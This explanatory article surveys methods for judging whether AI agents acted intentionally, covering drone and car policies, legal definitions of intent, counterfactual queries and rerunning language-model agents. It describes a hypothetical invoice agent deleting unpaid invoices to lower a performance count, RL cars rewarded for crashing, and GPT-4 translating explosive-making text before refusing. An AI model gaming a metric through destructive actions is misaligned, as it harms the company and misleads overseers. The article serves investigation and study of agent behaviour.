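The three were almost impossible to tell apart on the original record, but a single scenario with a high scope separated them clearly. Such scenarios generally had a drier road, a more hesitant pedestrian and no truck, all of which give the driver more control.

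The scores match the designs, but the test was an easy one. The researchers designed the cars and the accident by hand to illustrate the method, so none of the three policies came from reinforcement learning. Cano Córdoba says that a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgments of the agents' intentions. Those judgments can be wrong, so it would also be useful to train agents on known rewards, some with a bonus for collisions, and give them to analysts who don't know which agents had the bonus.

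The model counts a collision when the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other both along the street and across it. (Both texts print "or" instead of "and", presumably by mistake, since "or" would include a pedestrian at the far end of the street.) Speed isn't part of the definition, so a car that has stopped 4 metres short of someone on the crossing counts as a collision. The scores therefore measure how strongly each car tends to get near the pedestrian. For a real inquiry, the set of outcome states should contain only the harm itself.

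### Choosing the comparison and the thresholds

The highest and lowest probabilities depend on which policies the analyst admits to the comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave out cars that stop when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres. A car that never moves will hardly ever hit anyone, and comparing every driver with it would be unfair. But the same freedom allows an interested party to change the score. The shortcut drone's quotient at A1 can be almost anything:

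| Policies in the comparison | Lowest | Highest | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policies in the gust model | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| The same, plus staying on the ground | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| None that turn back into the zone after a gust | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Only those that leave A1 diagonally | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0 |

A prosecutor could argue for the third row, on the grounds that doubling back is never sensible for a drone. The operator could argue for the last, on the grounds that a delivery drone has to take the shortest route. The scope threshold offers some protection, because a scope of 0.14 would lead to a finding of "not enough evidence" rather than an acquittal. Even so, a third party should choose the comparison before anyone calculates a score.

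Adding the option to stay on the ground also raises the quotient of the drone that goes round, from 0 to 0.20. Its flight is the same, but it now has a safer alternative that it doesn't take.

Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds in the study "reasonable arbitrary choices" and says that all stakeholders should ideally agree on them beforehand. The thesis suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, with stricter thresholds for a criminal trial than for a civil claim. Stricter thresholds require stronger evidence, but the quotient measures how close a policy comes to an extreme, so a score of 0.84 doesn't mean there is an 84 per cent chance that the agent aimed at the outcome. Working out that chance would require knowing how often policies with that score have that aim, and nobody has that figure.

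The stopping rule makes a verdict more likely. In the study, the scope rose gradually from 0.18, and the program stopped when it reached 0.50. Collecting data until a result becomes significant is a similar mistake, because a lucky batch can end the search. The researchers also sampled 100 scenarios for each car and found the same separation, so early stopping probably didn't mislead them. In a real case, the number of scenarios should be fixed in advance.

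They also allow the analyst to favour scenarios with a high scope, which is reasonable because an agent that can't affect the outcome reveals little about itself. But it makes the scope threshold a weaker safeguard, because the analyst can meet it by picking suitable scenarios. A pooled scope of 0.50 also describes mostly invented days. The average scope on the recorded day was 0.18, and further sampling doesn't change that. An investigator should report both figures, because the extra scenarios can show what the car's policy tends towards, while the low original figure suggests that a different driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too.

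Finally, every automatically varied scenario ends in a collision. This doesn't force a high score, because the quotient depends on what the policy would do from each state and not on how the record ended. The cautious car, for example, scored 0.14. But the car and the pedestrian follow the same path every time, so the scenarios never include one where the pedestrian is still on the pavement and the car slows down to wait for a better chance to hit them. Cano Córdoba expects that behaviour to distinguish a driver who means harm from a reckless one. An expert would have to add such a scenario by hand.

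### When the model is wrong or the agent is mistaken

All the probabilities come from the model. If gusts were twice as common, the highest and lowest probabilities at A1 would be 0.84 and 0.36, and the shortcut drone's would be 0.68. Its quotient would fall from 0.82 to 0.67, below the upper threshold, even though the arrows on its policy map stayed the same. An investigator who is unsure how common gusts are should calculate the quotient across the plausible range and check whether the verdict stays the same.

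Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept that the method needs a correct model containing everything relevant, and that in many cases no such model exists. They hope that realistic driving simulators and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular machines or places, will provide one. Where exact calculation takes too long, they suggest estimating the probabilities from many simulated runs. This is faster but less precise, and it doesn't correct errors in the model, because the runs are generated from that same model.

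The policy also has to be a function from the model's states to actions. If the agent is a neural network that receives camera images, the analyst has to work out which action it would take in each state of the model, or at least in the relevant ones. If the agent has a limited memory, this work is multiplied by the number of memory states. If the policy chooses actions at random, the analyst has to sample it enough times to estimate the probability of each action. Other drivers and pedestrians are treated as part of the environment. This is reasonable for judging a single agent, provided the model predicts their behaviour accurately, but it doesn't work for several agents that pursue an aim together.

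The measures also leave out what the agent believed. In an example from the thesis, a self-driving car's camera confuses 30 and 80 on speed signs, so the car accelerates to 80 in a 30 km/h zone. The method would find evidence that the car speeds intentionally, but only in slow zones, while inspecting its internals would show that it was trying to obey the limit.

Cano Córdoba replies that the behaviour is systematic and that, for other road users, it is "functionally equivalent" to deliberate speeding. That is a fair answer to whether the manufacturer should pay for the damage. It is less useful to an engineer deciding whether to fix the camera or the reward, or to a court that treats mistakes and deliberate acts differently. The analyst can often use the same method to tell the two apart, by including the camera's reading in the state and adding scenarios in which it reads "30" correctly.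 If the car then slows down, the fault is in the camera.

The other reply concerns recklessness and negligence, which Cano Córdoba expects to produce middling quotients, especially in the counterfactual scenarios. The reckless car's score of 0.53 fits this expectation, but the shortcut drone in stronger gusts also gets a middling score, 0.67, and an agent balancing two goals could get any score. Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, which the quotient does not measure. A middling score is therefore a reason to look further. The thesis, like the 2023 paper, claims only to measure evidence of intentional behaviour.

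### Putting the questions to the program

Judson and colleagues, a team that shares several members with the first, don't use an environment model. Their method, the one that distinguished the reasonable, impatient and pathological cars at the intersection, covers only what the agent would have decided, not what would have happened next.

The method starts from the agent's program and the log of its inputs at a critical moment. Symbolic execution first turns the program into a logical formula by running it with some inputs left unknown and recording, for every path through the code, which inputs lead there and the resulting decision. An SMT solver then answers the investigator's question by determining whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once.

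The investigator can take a family of situations, such as every position of the other car within a certain stretch of road, and ask whether the agent would stay put in at least one of them (a "might" counterfactual) or move in all of them (a "would" counterfactual). The solver proves its answer for the whole family, whereas the car study sampled 20 new scenarios. When the solver finds a case that settles the question, it returns that case, which the investigator can use to frame the next question. The family excludes the recorded situation, so the answer can't depend on what the agent did then. The investigator uses a separate factual query to confirm that the program did choose to move, which rules out explanations such as a brake failure.

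The three cars learned their policies by reinforcement learning from different rewards. The reasonable one received heavy penalties for crashes, the impatient one was rewarded only for speed, and the pathological one received a large reward for crashing. The investigator first asked whether the car would have moved whatever the other car was signalling. The answer was no for the reasonable car and yes for the other two. When the next question also let the other car's position vary, the impatient car still moved in every case, but the pathological one sometimes stayed where it was. Two questions were therefore enough to separate three learned policies with known rewards, a more convincing test than one with handwritten drivers.

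Each question about the signal took about eight seconds to answer. Questions about a range of positions took two to five minutes each, because they created 19 paths through the program instead of three. Adding a third car that did not affect the decision roughly doubled the time for the signal questions but added no paths.

Working from the code also catches faults that a policy map can miss. In another test, a program used a decision tree to estimate a person's risk of diabetes. The tree expected a body mass index based on kilograms and metres, but the program calculated it from pounds and inches, so it classified a high-risk person as low-risk. Examining only the tree would not have revealed the fault, because the tree was correct. The query took about four seconds and found a weight at which the program would have classified the person as high-risk.

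A later paper by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, *soid*, describes the software and adds a web interface for people without programming experience. The user picks the critical moment with a slider, changes the other cars' positions or signals through menus, and asks whether the car might or would have moved. The software still relies on some other mechanism to guarantee that the log is authentic.

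| | Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Judson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the agent | A policy over the model's states | The program's code, which must be deterministic |
| Model of the environment | A full MDP with accurate probabilities | None |
| Record | The states leading to the outcome | An authentic log of the inputs at the critical moment |
| Choices left to people | The outcome, comparison policies, thresholds and scenarios | The moment, the altered situations and the behaviour to ask about |
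| Answer | How much the agent could affect the outcome, and how close it came to the extreme | Yes or no, with an example where one exists |
| Deep neural networks | Someone must first translate them into a policy over the model's states | Not supported in the published version |

For the drone, a query to the program would show that it steers right at A2, into the zone. The query could not show that the detour policy enters B2 with probability 0.82, or that the wind leaves every policy with a risk of at least 0.19. The investigator also has to think of the right question. Queries exposed the pathological car only when someone asked about a situation in which a normal driver would go and a driver setting a trap would wait.

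If the investigator has both the code and a good model, it makes sense to start with the code, because its answers about what the agent would decide don't depend on anyone's estimate of the wind and can reveal errors in the policy map. The scope and quotient can then show how much those decisions mattered. If the model is poor, the investigator can still say what the agent would have decided, but should not give a probability that those decisions would cause the harm.

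## Deciding what the agent was aiming at

An intention quotient of 1 shows that no admissible policy was more likely to bring about the outcome, but it doesn't show what the agent was aiming at. Suppose two drones, a courier and a spotter, fly across the nine-square city in calm air. The courier earns the usual reward, which penalises only distance. The spotter earns the same reward plus 5 points for entering the no-fly zone, perhaps because its owner wants photographs of a police compound. Both fly diagonally from A1 through B2 to C3.

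Their arrows can match on the other squares too. If something pushes the spotter to A2, it steers right, into the zone. For the courier, going right from A2 is as good as going round, so it may have learned to steer right as well. The same applies to steering up at B1. If all nine arrows match, both drones have a quotient of 1 wherever they can still choose whether to enter.

An agent acts deliberately whether it aims at something as a means or as an end, so both drones enter B2 deliberately. The courier uses B2 as a shortcut, while the spotter earns points just for being there. This difference affects how to fix them. If entering carried a new penalty of 1 point, a retrained courier would go round the zone, because the shortcut saves it only 0.6 points. The spotter would keep entering, because it would still gain 4 points by doing so.

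### Moving the zone or the destination

An investigator can tell the drones apart by moving one thing they might be pursuing and leaving everything else in place. This works if the drones take a city map as input and were trained on many different maps.

If the investigator moves the zone from B2 to A2, the courier still flies diagonally through B2, where flying is now legal. The spotter steers up to A2, because the bonus is worth more than the extra 0.6 of distance. The investigator can then return the zone to B2 and move the destination to A3, the top left corner. The courier now flies straight up. The spotter still turns into B2, even though it can't reach A3 from there, and the delivery fails.

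A weaker preference is easier to miss. With a bonus of only 0.3, the spotter would not make the detour to A2, and the investigator might conclude that it had no preference for the zone. A better test starts where two routes are equally long. From A2, the routes to C3 through B2 and B3 are both 2.4 long. If the investigator marks B2 as the zone, then B3, then B2 again, and the drone's arrow switches every time, the drone is following the zone. Lengthening one of the routes then shows how much extra distance it will fly to reach the zone.

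### The same policy or a retrained one

Suppose instead that each drone's only input is the square it is on. Moving the zone doesn't change either drone's input, so all the arrows stay the same. An investigator might conclude that the spotter was never aiming for the zone, even though its reward was for going there.

The query shows that the spotter's present policy doesn't track the zone. If the police compound moved across town, the drone would keep visiting the old site. To find out whether the reward was driving it towards the zone, the investigator has to retrain it with the zone somewhere else. A retrained spotter will go to the new site, while a retrained courier will ignore it.

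Querying the fixed policy shows what the machine in the accident would have done. Retraining produces a different machine, whose behaviour is evidence about the reward and the training conditions, and so about the people who chose them. Retraining needs several runs, because chance can settle a tie differently each time, as it might for the courier at A2.

A change to the reward function always requires retraining, since a trained policy no longer uses the reward. But an investigator can often remove the thing that earned the reward. Taking the soil out of the vacuum's plant pot changes the state, and the existing policy can respond to that change if the vacuum can detect soil.

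### Four conditions for direct intent

These tests need a definition of aim. Ashton's 2021 article sets four conditions for saying an agent directly intended a result by taking an action.

| Condition | What it requires | The courier's entry into B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free agency | The agent could have chosen another action | It could have steered up or right |
| Knowledge | The agent can observe or infer the result | It receives its own position |
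| Foreseeable causality | By the agent's own estimate, the action can cause the result | Met only if the drone has such an estimate |
| Aim | The agent aims at the result or desires it | Needs a test |

The third condition requires only that the result be possible, so even an unlikely result meets it. The fourth is the hardest to apply to software. In the June 2021 version, Ashton lets an investigator infer an "implicit aim" whenever the agent could foresee that an available alternative was less likely to cause the result. He argues that courts already reason this way. For example, a court doesn't need a theory of the shooter's desires when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires.

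As written, the clause is far too broad. A commuter who drives to work would count as aiming at a crash, because staying at home would have made one less likely. The drone that goes round the zone in gusty weather has no implicit aim, because no other route carries less risk of entry, but it would count as having one if an engineer added a command for staying on the ground. Ashton recognised part of this problem, noting that a car built on this principle might never leave the garage.

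He later dropped the clause and suggested a counterfactual one, under which the agent aims at a result if it would choose a different action were its current action unable to produce that result. This gives the right answer for both the courier and the drone that goes round. If steering diagonally from A1 could no longer take the courier to B2, the courier would lose its shortcut and steer some other way, so it was aiming at B2. The drone would still steer up if gusts could never carry it into B2, so it was not aiming to enter B2.

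Whether an agent was aiming at a result depends on how the investigator describes that result. Both the courier and the spotter aim to be in B2, but only the spotter aims to be over a no-fly zone, because the courier would fly the same way if the authorities lifted the ban.

The description could matter in court. In *Taaffe*, an English case that Ashton discusses, a man brought in cannabis thinking it was currency, and wrongly thought that importing currency was a crime. The court judged him on the facts as he believed them and acquitted him. If a courier drone's map showed no no-fly zones, its operator could similarly argue that the drone "believed" B2 was an ordinary square. A prosecutor might answer that ignorance of the law is no excuse. The outcome would depend on whether the boundary of a no-fly zone counts as fact or law.

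### Means and side effects

Under Ashton's rule for means, an agent also directly intends any intermediate result that its action causes and that is necessary for something else it intends. He cites a defendant who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The man's purpose was honest, but he still intended to corrupt a public official.

The word "necessary" in the rule is hard to apply to the courier drone. The drone can reach C3 without entering B2, so B2 is necessary only for delivery by the shortest route, which has a length of 2.8. To apply the rule, the investigator has to describe the drone's goal as arriving by that route. This is reasonable, since the drone's reward measures only distance, but an operator's lawyer would describe the goal as delivering the parcel.

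Oblique intent covers results that the agent neither wanted nor needed. Ashton's 2020 preprint illustrates it with a changed version of the city. The authorities have lifted the ban on B2, and a developer has built a skyscraper on the diagonal between B2 and C3. Intentionally flying close to the skyscraper is an offence. The drone still flies from A1 through B2 to C3. It intended the leg from B2 to C3, which its policy selected and which took it to its destination. It could not fly that leg without passing the skyscraper, so Ashton concludes that the drone obliquely intended to fly close to it.

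The drone's values are the same as before the developer built the tower, but this doesn't affect the verdict because oblique intent doesn't require desire. Ashton wants the category partly to stop designers from avoiding liability by deliberately giving a drone a poor model of the world. But his definition also requires the agent to *know* that the side effect is almost certain, and a drone with no skyscraper among its states doesn't know this. The example counts as oblique intent only if a court asks what a reasonable drone or its designer would have known.

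In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) counts a side effect as obliquely intended if it is nearly certain given the action, or nearly certain given that the intended result occurs. The second condition covers a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. The bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, so the passengers will probably live, but if his plan succeeds, they will almost certainly die.

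For the drone in the gust model, this test's answer depends on which result was intended. When the drone steers diagonally from B2, it flies past the tower with a probability of 0.8. If the intended result is flying the diagonal leg, the drone always passes the tower when it succeeds. If the intended result is arriving at C3, the drone succeeds on every flight but passes the tower on only 80 per cent of them, too few to count as "almost certain". An investigator should therefore state the intended result before calculating anything.

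The June 2021 definition also covered people who were trying to prevent the harm, such as a surgeon who attempts a desperate operation knowing that the patient will almost certainly die. Ashton later added an exception for an agent whose purpose is the opposite of the side effect.

### What a high value means

Ashton's preprint treats B2 as the square the calm drone most wants to enter, because it has the highest value next to A1. But a square can have a high value only because it is close to something the agent wants.

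For the spotter, which does want to be in B2, the method gives the opposite of the right answer:

| | Courier | Spotter |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A2 and of B1 | −2.4 | 2.6 |
| Value of B2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Q-value of steering diagonally from A1 | −2.8 | 2.2 |
| Q-value of steering up from A1 | −3.4 | 1.6 |

A square's value includes only future reward. By the time the spotter is in B2, it has already collected its 5 points and only has the flight to C3 left. The bonus therefore raises the values of the squares before B2. As a result, B2 has the lowest value for the spotter of the three squares next to A1, even though entering it earns the bonus.

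The Q-values don't settle the matter either. For both drones, the diagonal's Q-value is exactly 0.6 higher than that of steering up, since the spotter can still collect its bonus from A2. To find out what makes B2 attractive, an investigator has to know where the reward comes from, or move the zone and the destination separately.

### Intention as the reason for a choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the reasons for a choice. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because if they were going to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them.

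The definition separates aims from side effects. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have had no reason to start the fire if someone had guaranteed him the money, but he would still have started it if Alice's car had been certain to burn anyway.

An agent sometimes needs several reasons to act. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would still give for the other two. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to be the reason, provided that guaranteeing all of them would change her choice and guaranteeing only some of them would not. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives but which doesn't affect her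 choice.

The agent must also have caused the outcome on that occasion. In a third example, a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine picks the fatal direction at random, the spy didn't intentionally cause that loss, even though the spy wanted it.

In the formal version, which uses a causal model of the agent's choices, the central condition is

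expected reward from the actual policy ≤ expected reward from some alternative policy, with the intended outcomes fixed as they were under the actual policy

The courier's alternative is to steer up from A1, which would normally cost 3.4 instead of 2.8. But if the drone were going to end up in B2 whichever way it steered, steering up would be at least as good, so the courier intended to be in B2. Passing the skyscraper fails the test, because a guarantee that the drone would pass it anyway would not make a longer route any more attractive.

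Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention, because the causal model has to be the agent's own. They illustrate it with an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

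### An earlier definition and the plane bomber

This approach builds on a definition that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Their test for which variables an agent meant to affect works in much the same way, and Ashton applies it to the plane bomber. The man values the insurance at 100 and his alternative, an afternoon's shopping, at 1. He values the passengers' deaths at, say, -10.

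Planting the bomb gives him 100 − 10 = 90. If he were going to get the insurance money anyway, shopping would be worth 1 + 100 = 101, so he would go shopping. The payout is therefore one of his reasons. If instead the deaths were going to happen anyway, shopping would be worth 1 − 10 = −9 and he would still plant the bomb, so the deaths are not one of his reasons and the definition treats them as unintended. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result. Neither definition covers oblique intent, so a court that relied on either would need Ashton's extra rule for side effects to convict this man of murder.

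Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require an intended outcome to be the best one the action could lead to. Ashton finds this extreme, because people often aim for something that is merely good enough. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of a video app that earns reward for the time its user spends watching. The app earns the most when the user happens to fall asleep with it running, but it can't make this happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the app intends the viewing time it gets from a sleeping user and not the time it gets by showing addictive videos. Ward and colleagues' definition reverses this, because it doesn't allow an agent to intentionally cause something that would have happened whatever the agent did.

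### Testing for intention from the outside

An investigator can rarely inspect an agent's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that leaves out expected reward. Under this definition, an outcome was a reason for the agent's original policy if the agent changes that policy when someone fixes the outcome in advance.

The behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two assumptions. The agent must choose the best available policy after every possible change to its environment, and it must keep its old policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternatives. Without the second assumption, an agent could lose its reason for an action but keep doing it out of indifference, as Alice might if she found watering soothing.

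No trained drone meets the first assumption. A drone whose only input is its position would keep the same arrows no matter what was guaranteed, so by the behavioural test it would have intended nothing. The definition requires an agent that can adapt to each change, and a simple policy would have to be retrained to do that. A fixed policy can pass the test only if its inputs reveal the change and it was trained to respond.

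Ward and colleagues reinterpret experiments by two other teams on *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so the coin had not been its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

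Both agents would look like coin collectors on the original levels. The first was also rewarded for the coin, so anyone who inferred its aim from the reward would have been wrong. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test every combination of outcomes, so strictly the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this change as evidence that the model gave its first answer in order to get the user medical help.

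In another demonstration, the model's instructions were to get a user to say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept giving hints. The apple case serves as a control because it shows that the model did not stop at just any mention of fruit.

The last demonstration shows why a control is needed. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives, and stopped once the user no longer needed teaching. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An investigator could check by mentioning C-4 without saying that the user knows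 how to make it. If the model still refuses, the user's claim to know how to make it was not what changed the model's answer.

The same precaution applies to drones and vacuums. If an investigator empties the plant pot to see whether the vacuum still heads for it, the pot also becomes lighter and looks different. A useful comparison would be to fill it with something that looks like soil but earns no reward.

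### Intentions read from logs

An investigator who has only logs can still use Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' method of inferring intentions from policy graphs. If the analyst's list of goals includes "enter the no-fly zone" and the probability threshold for attributing an intention is 0.5, a drone with a 0.82 probability of entering from A1 counts as intending to enter.

This method can't separate aims from side effects. If the analyst also lists "fly past the skyscraper", the drone in calm air counts as intending that too, because it does so on every flight. The courier and the spotter would produce the same graph, so they would count as having the same intentions. An agent that tries to do something difficult and usually fails, like the distant assassin, would count as having no intentions.

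The graph is still useful for finding which outcomes an agent's behaviour reliably leads to, especially in a log of thousands of moves. The investigator can then test this shortlist of outcomes by changing the agent's situation or retraining the agent.

### What training led the agent to expect

Another approach is to ask what future the agent's values were based on. Yau, Russell and Hadfield prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, in general, nobody can work this out from the learned values after training. In their proof, an agent can go to one of two rooms, each with one exit worth 2 points and another worth 1. Both first moves end up with a Q-value of 2, and the starting position also has a value of 2, whichever room the agent expects to visit.

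The proof covers problems with more than one best policy, which are common. The same difficulty arises in the drone example at A2, where the value of −2.4 fits both a route through the zone and a route around it.

Their remedy is to collect the missing information during training. Alongside each Q-value, the program keeps a belief map, a running estimate of how often the agent will go on to visit each state and take each action there. Every time the program updates a Q-value, it updates the matching map *H* in the same way:

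*H*(state, action) ← *H*(state, action) + α × [1 for this state and action + γ × *H*(next state, best next action) − *H*(state, action)]

Here α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount on later events. The update rule is the same as the one for Q-values, except that a tally mark replaces the reward. If the map and the Q-values both start at zero, each Q-value is exactly the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by its reward.

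If a drone steers up from A1 in calm air and then goes round the zone, its map has one visit each to A1 (up), A2 (diagonal) and B3 (right). If a drone detours into the zone, its map has one visit each to A1 (up), A2 (right) and B2 (diagonal). Both maps add up to −3.4, but only the second contains B2.

The map can also show where the reward comes from. For the spotter's diagonal move from A1, the first step contributes −1.4 + 5 = 3.6 and the second −1.4, for a total of 2.2. An investigator who knows the reward for each step can see that the drone prefers this flight to an ordinary delivery because it enters the zone.

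The match is exact when the program stores the values in a table. It is only approximate with neural networks, which start from random numbers, but Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative.

Running the trained policy forward many times and counting where it goes is simpler than using a belief map and needs no preparation during training. It is also better for estimating what the policy will bring about, because it can use the real conditions. The two methods give different answers when training misled the agent. Yau and colleagues trained one agent to play blackjack from a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Its belief map greatly overstated how often it would go bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped drawing so early. Running the policy forward with a fair deck would show the cautious play but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

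The same could happen to a drone. Suppose it learned to steer right at A2 in a faulty simulator, where the wind always carried it up to B3. In the still air of the real city, steering right takes it into the no-fly zone at B2. The entry is a mistake, because the drone's belief map contains B3 and not B2, but it looks deliberate in a forward simulation with real weather, which shows the drone entering every time.

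Few developers will have kept such a map. But recording one doesn't change what the agent learns, so a developer who still has the training code, data and random seeds could repeat the training and record the map this time. If the repeated run produces the same policy, its map should describe the original agent.

### Agents without a model of the world

The agent chooses its actions without using the maps that Yau and colleagues describe as its beliefs. Ashton's third condition requires the agent to foresee the result by its own estimate, which a model-free agent seems unable to do because it never learned to predict results.

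In 2020, Ashton thought that most people would say a program that has mastered Pac-Man intends to finish the level, even though it only reacts to what is on the screen. The following year he observed that a model-free agent does make plans of a kind, because reward from later states feeds back into the values of earlier ones.

Ashton and Franklin go further and argue that such an agent can act with intent if one judges it together with the environment that trained it. They compare its behaviour to fast, habitual human thinking. Someone who has driven home from the same office for ten years may not think about the route, but we would still say she drove home intentionally, because she used foresight when she learned the way. On this view, the agent's training in the simulator is similar, because the consequences of its actions there shaped its policy.

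An obvious objection is that the commuter, unlike the agent, can still say where the road leads, and that any knowledge in the simulator belongs to the people who built it. This objection is strong where a charge depends on foresight. Pairing a model-free drone with its simulator might show that the developer, rather than the drone, could have foreseen the flight past the skyscraper.

The objection is weaker for direct aim. The spotter's policy leads into the zone because entering it earned reward during training, even if the drone never predicts that outcome. That seems enough to say that the policy aims at the zone, in the modest sense of a pattern in what it selects. Model-free agents can therefore aim at outcomes, but it makes little sense to look for oblique intent or recklessness in them.

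A model-free agent can do more than react. "Model-free" describes how an agent learned, and it can learn to plan without anyone building a planner into it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had done so while learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They could tell from signals inside its network which directions it would later push the boxes. When they altered those signals, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The agent also did better with extra time to compute before moving.

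That finding covers one kind of network in one game, and it doesn't show that a simple delivery drone plans. Still, an investigator can't rule out foresight just because the training method was model-free. Ward and colleagues cite a supporting theoretical result showing that an agent which adapts almost perfectly to changes in its environment must contain an approximate causal model of it, however it was trained.

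Lawyers disagree about how much it should matter what the agent was aiming at. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state. Courts infer, impute and sometimes invent it to assign blame and manage risk. If so, a court could find that a drone acted with intent without deciding whether it foresaw anything. Oxford Law Blogs takes the opposite view, partly because a rule that depends on intention might let people who use AI agents escape liability.

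The two sides could still agree on the evidence about the spotter. A finding that the spotter follows the zone around the map would be equally useful to a court willing to attribute intent to the drone and to one that wanted to know why the owner had set a 5-point bonus for going to the zone.

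## Agents whose full policy cannot be displayed

The vacuum's policy table had 3,200 states, which a computer can list in moments, but an agent that works from images or text has too many states for any computer to list. The number of possible colour images of just 64 by 64 pixels has 29,593 digits. The researchers who mapped the maze-solving network avoided this problem by keeping the maze fixed and moving only the mouse.

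It is much harder to know what to hold fixed for an agent built on a language model. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out some of what it writes, such as "open this file" or "send this email", and adds the results to the text. Developers often train these agents further by reinforcement learning. The agent's state includes the whole text so far, including its instructions, every document it has opened, the results of its actions and its own notes. With 50,000 possible tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts has 4,699 digits, and a long job can run to millions of tokens. The agent will almost never be in the same state twice, so an analyst can't build a reliable table from its logs either.

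Even in a single state, the policy is hard to read. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, but an action like deleting a file may come after three paragraphs of writing, and too many different paragraphs could lead to it for anyone to add up their probabilities. An investigator can estimate the total by running the agent many times from that state and measuring the fraction of runs in which it deletes the file. This method, called resampling, replaces the policy map with a sample of the policy at and around the recorded situation.

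### Rerunning the recorded moment

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices. Its instructions state that the company judges its work by how few invoices are open at the end of the day. The manager writes "Clear the old invoices before the audit", and the agent deletes forty invoices that customers haven't paid. It may have misunderstood the manager, or it may have deleted them to lower the count. The deletion may also have been a chance action that it would rarely repeat.

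The investigator first restores the recorded model version, sampling settings, tools and files, along with every message exactly as the agent received it. The tools should work on copies so that the reruns don't delete anything real. The investigator then runs the agent, say, 200 times and counts the runs in which it deletes unpaid invoices. Then they change one feature of the situation, run the agent another 200 times and compare the two deletion rates.

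Recorded tool results cover only what the agent requested during the original run. If a rerun opens a different file, the investigator needs a working copy of the company's system to supply its contents. A website the agent consulted may have changed since then, and a colleague who answered its questions may answer differently the second time.

The result also depends on where the investigator restarts the agent. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning becomes part of the text they continue. If the investigator restarts the agent just after it has written "deleting these brings the count to zero", it will probably delete the invoices nearly every time. Restarting it from the manager's message shows how often it comes up with that idea. If the deletion rates are 95 per cent and 3 per cent, the investigator can restart from points in between to find where deletion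 became likely.

### How much sixty reruns can show

Suppose the investigator has time for only sixty reruns, and the agent doesn't delete an unpaid invoice in any of them. If its true probability of doing so is *p*, the chance that sixty independent reruns all miss it is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

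After 60 clean reruns, the agent could still delete unpaid invoices up to about one time in twenty. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean reruns, so lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean reruns.

A rate of one in a thousand should worry the agent's developer, even if it may not worry a furniture company that gives the instruction once a year. If 5,000 companies give the agent a similar task every week, about five will lose invoices each week. Sixty reruns would have a 94 per cent chance of missing the problem.

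Even when the action recurs in the reruns, the estimate of its rate is rough. Twelve deletions in sixty reruns is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 12 to 32 per cent. The original incident shouldn't be in the count, because nobody would be investigating if it hadn't happened. Adding it to sixty reruns with no deletions would give a rate of 1.6 per cent even if the true rate were one in a million.

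Comparing two versions of a situation often takes more runs than people expect. The investigator needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At that level, someone who tests twenty changes that make no difference will get about one false alarm, so it makes sense to repeat any promising comparison with fresh runs before relying on it.

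### A fluke, a misreading or an aim

The three explanations of the lost invoices predict different results when the investigator changes the task. These invented figures show the number of runs out of 200 in which the agent deletes unpaid invoices:

| Version of the task | If it was a fluke | If it misread the manager | If it wanted a low count |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 | 140 | 140 |
| The manager says to archive paid invoices and keep the rest | 1 | 2 | 130 |
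| The company no longer counts open invoices | 1 | 140 | 4 |

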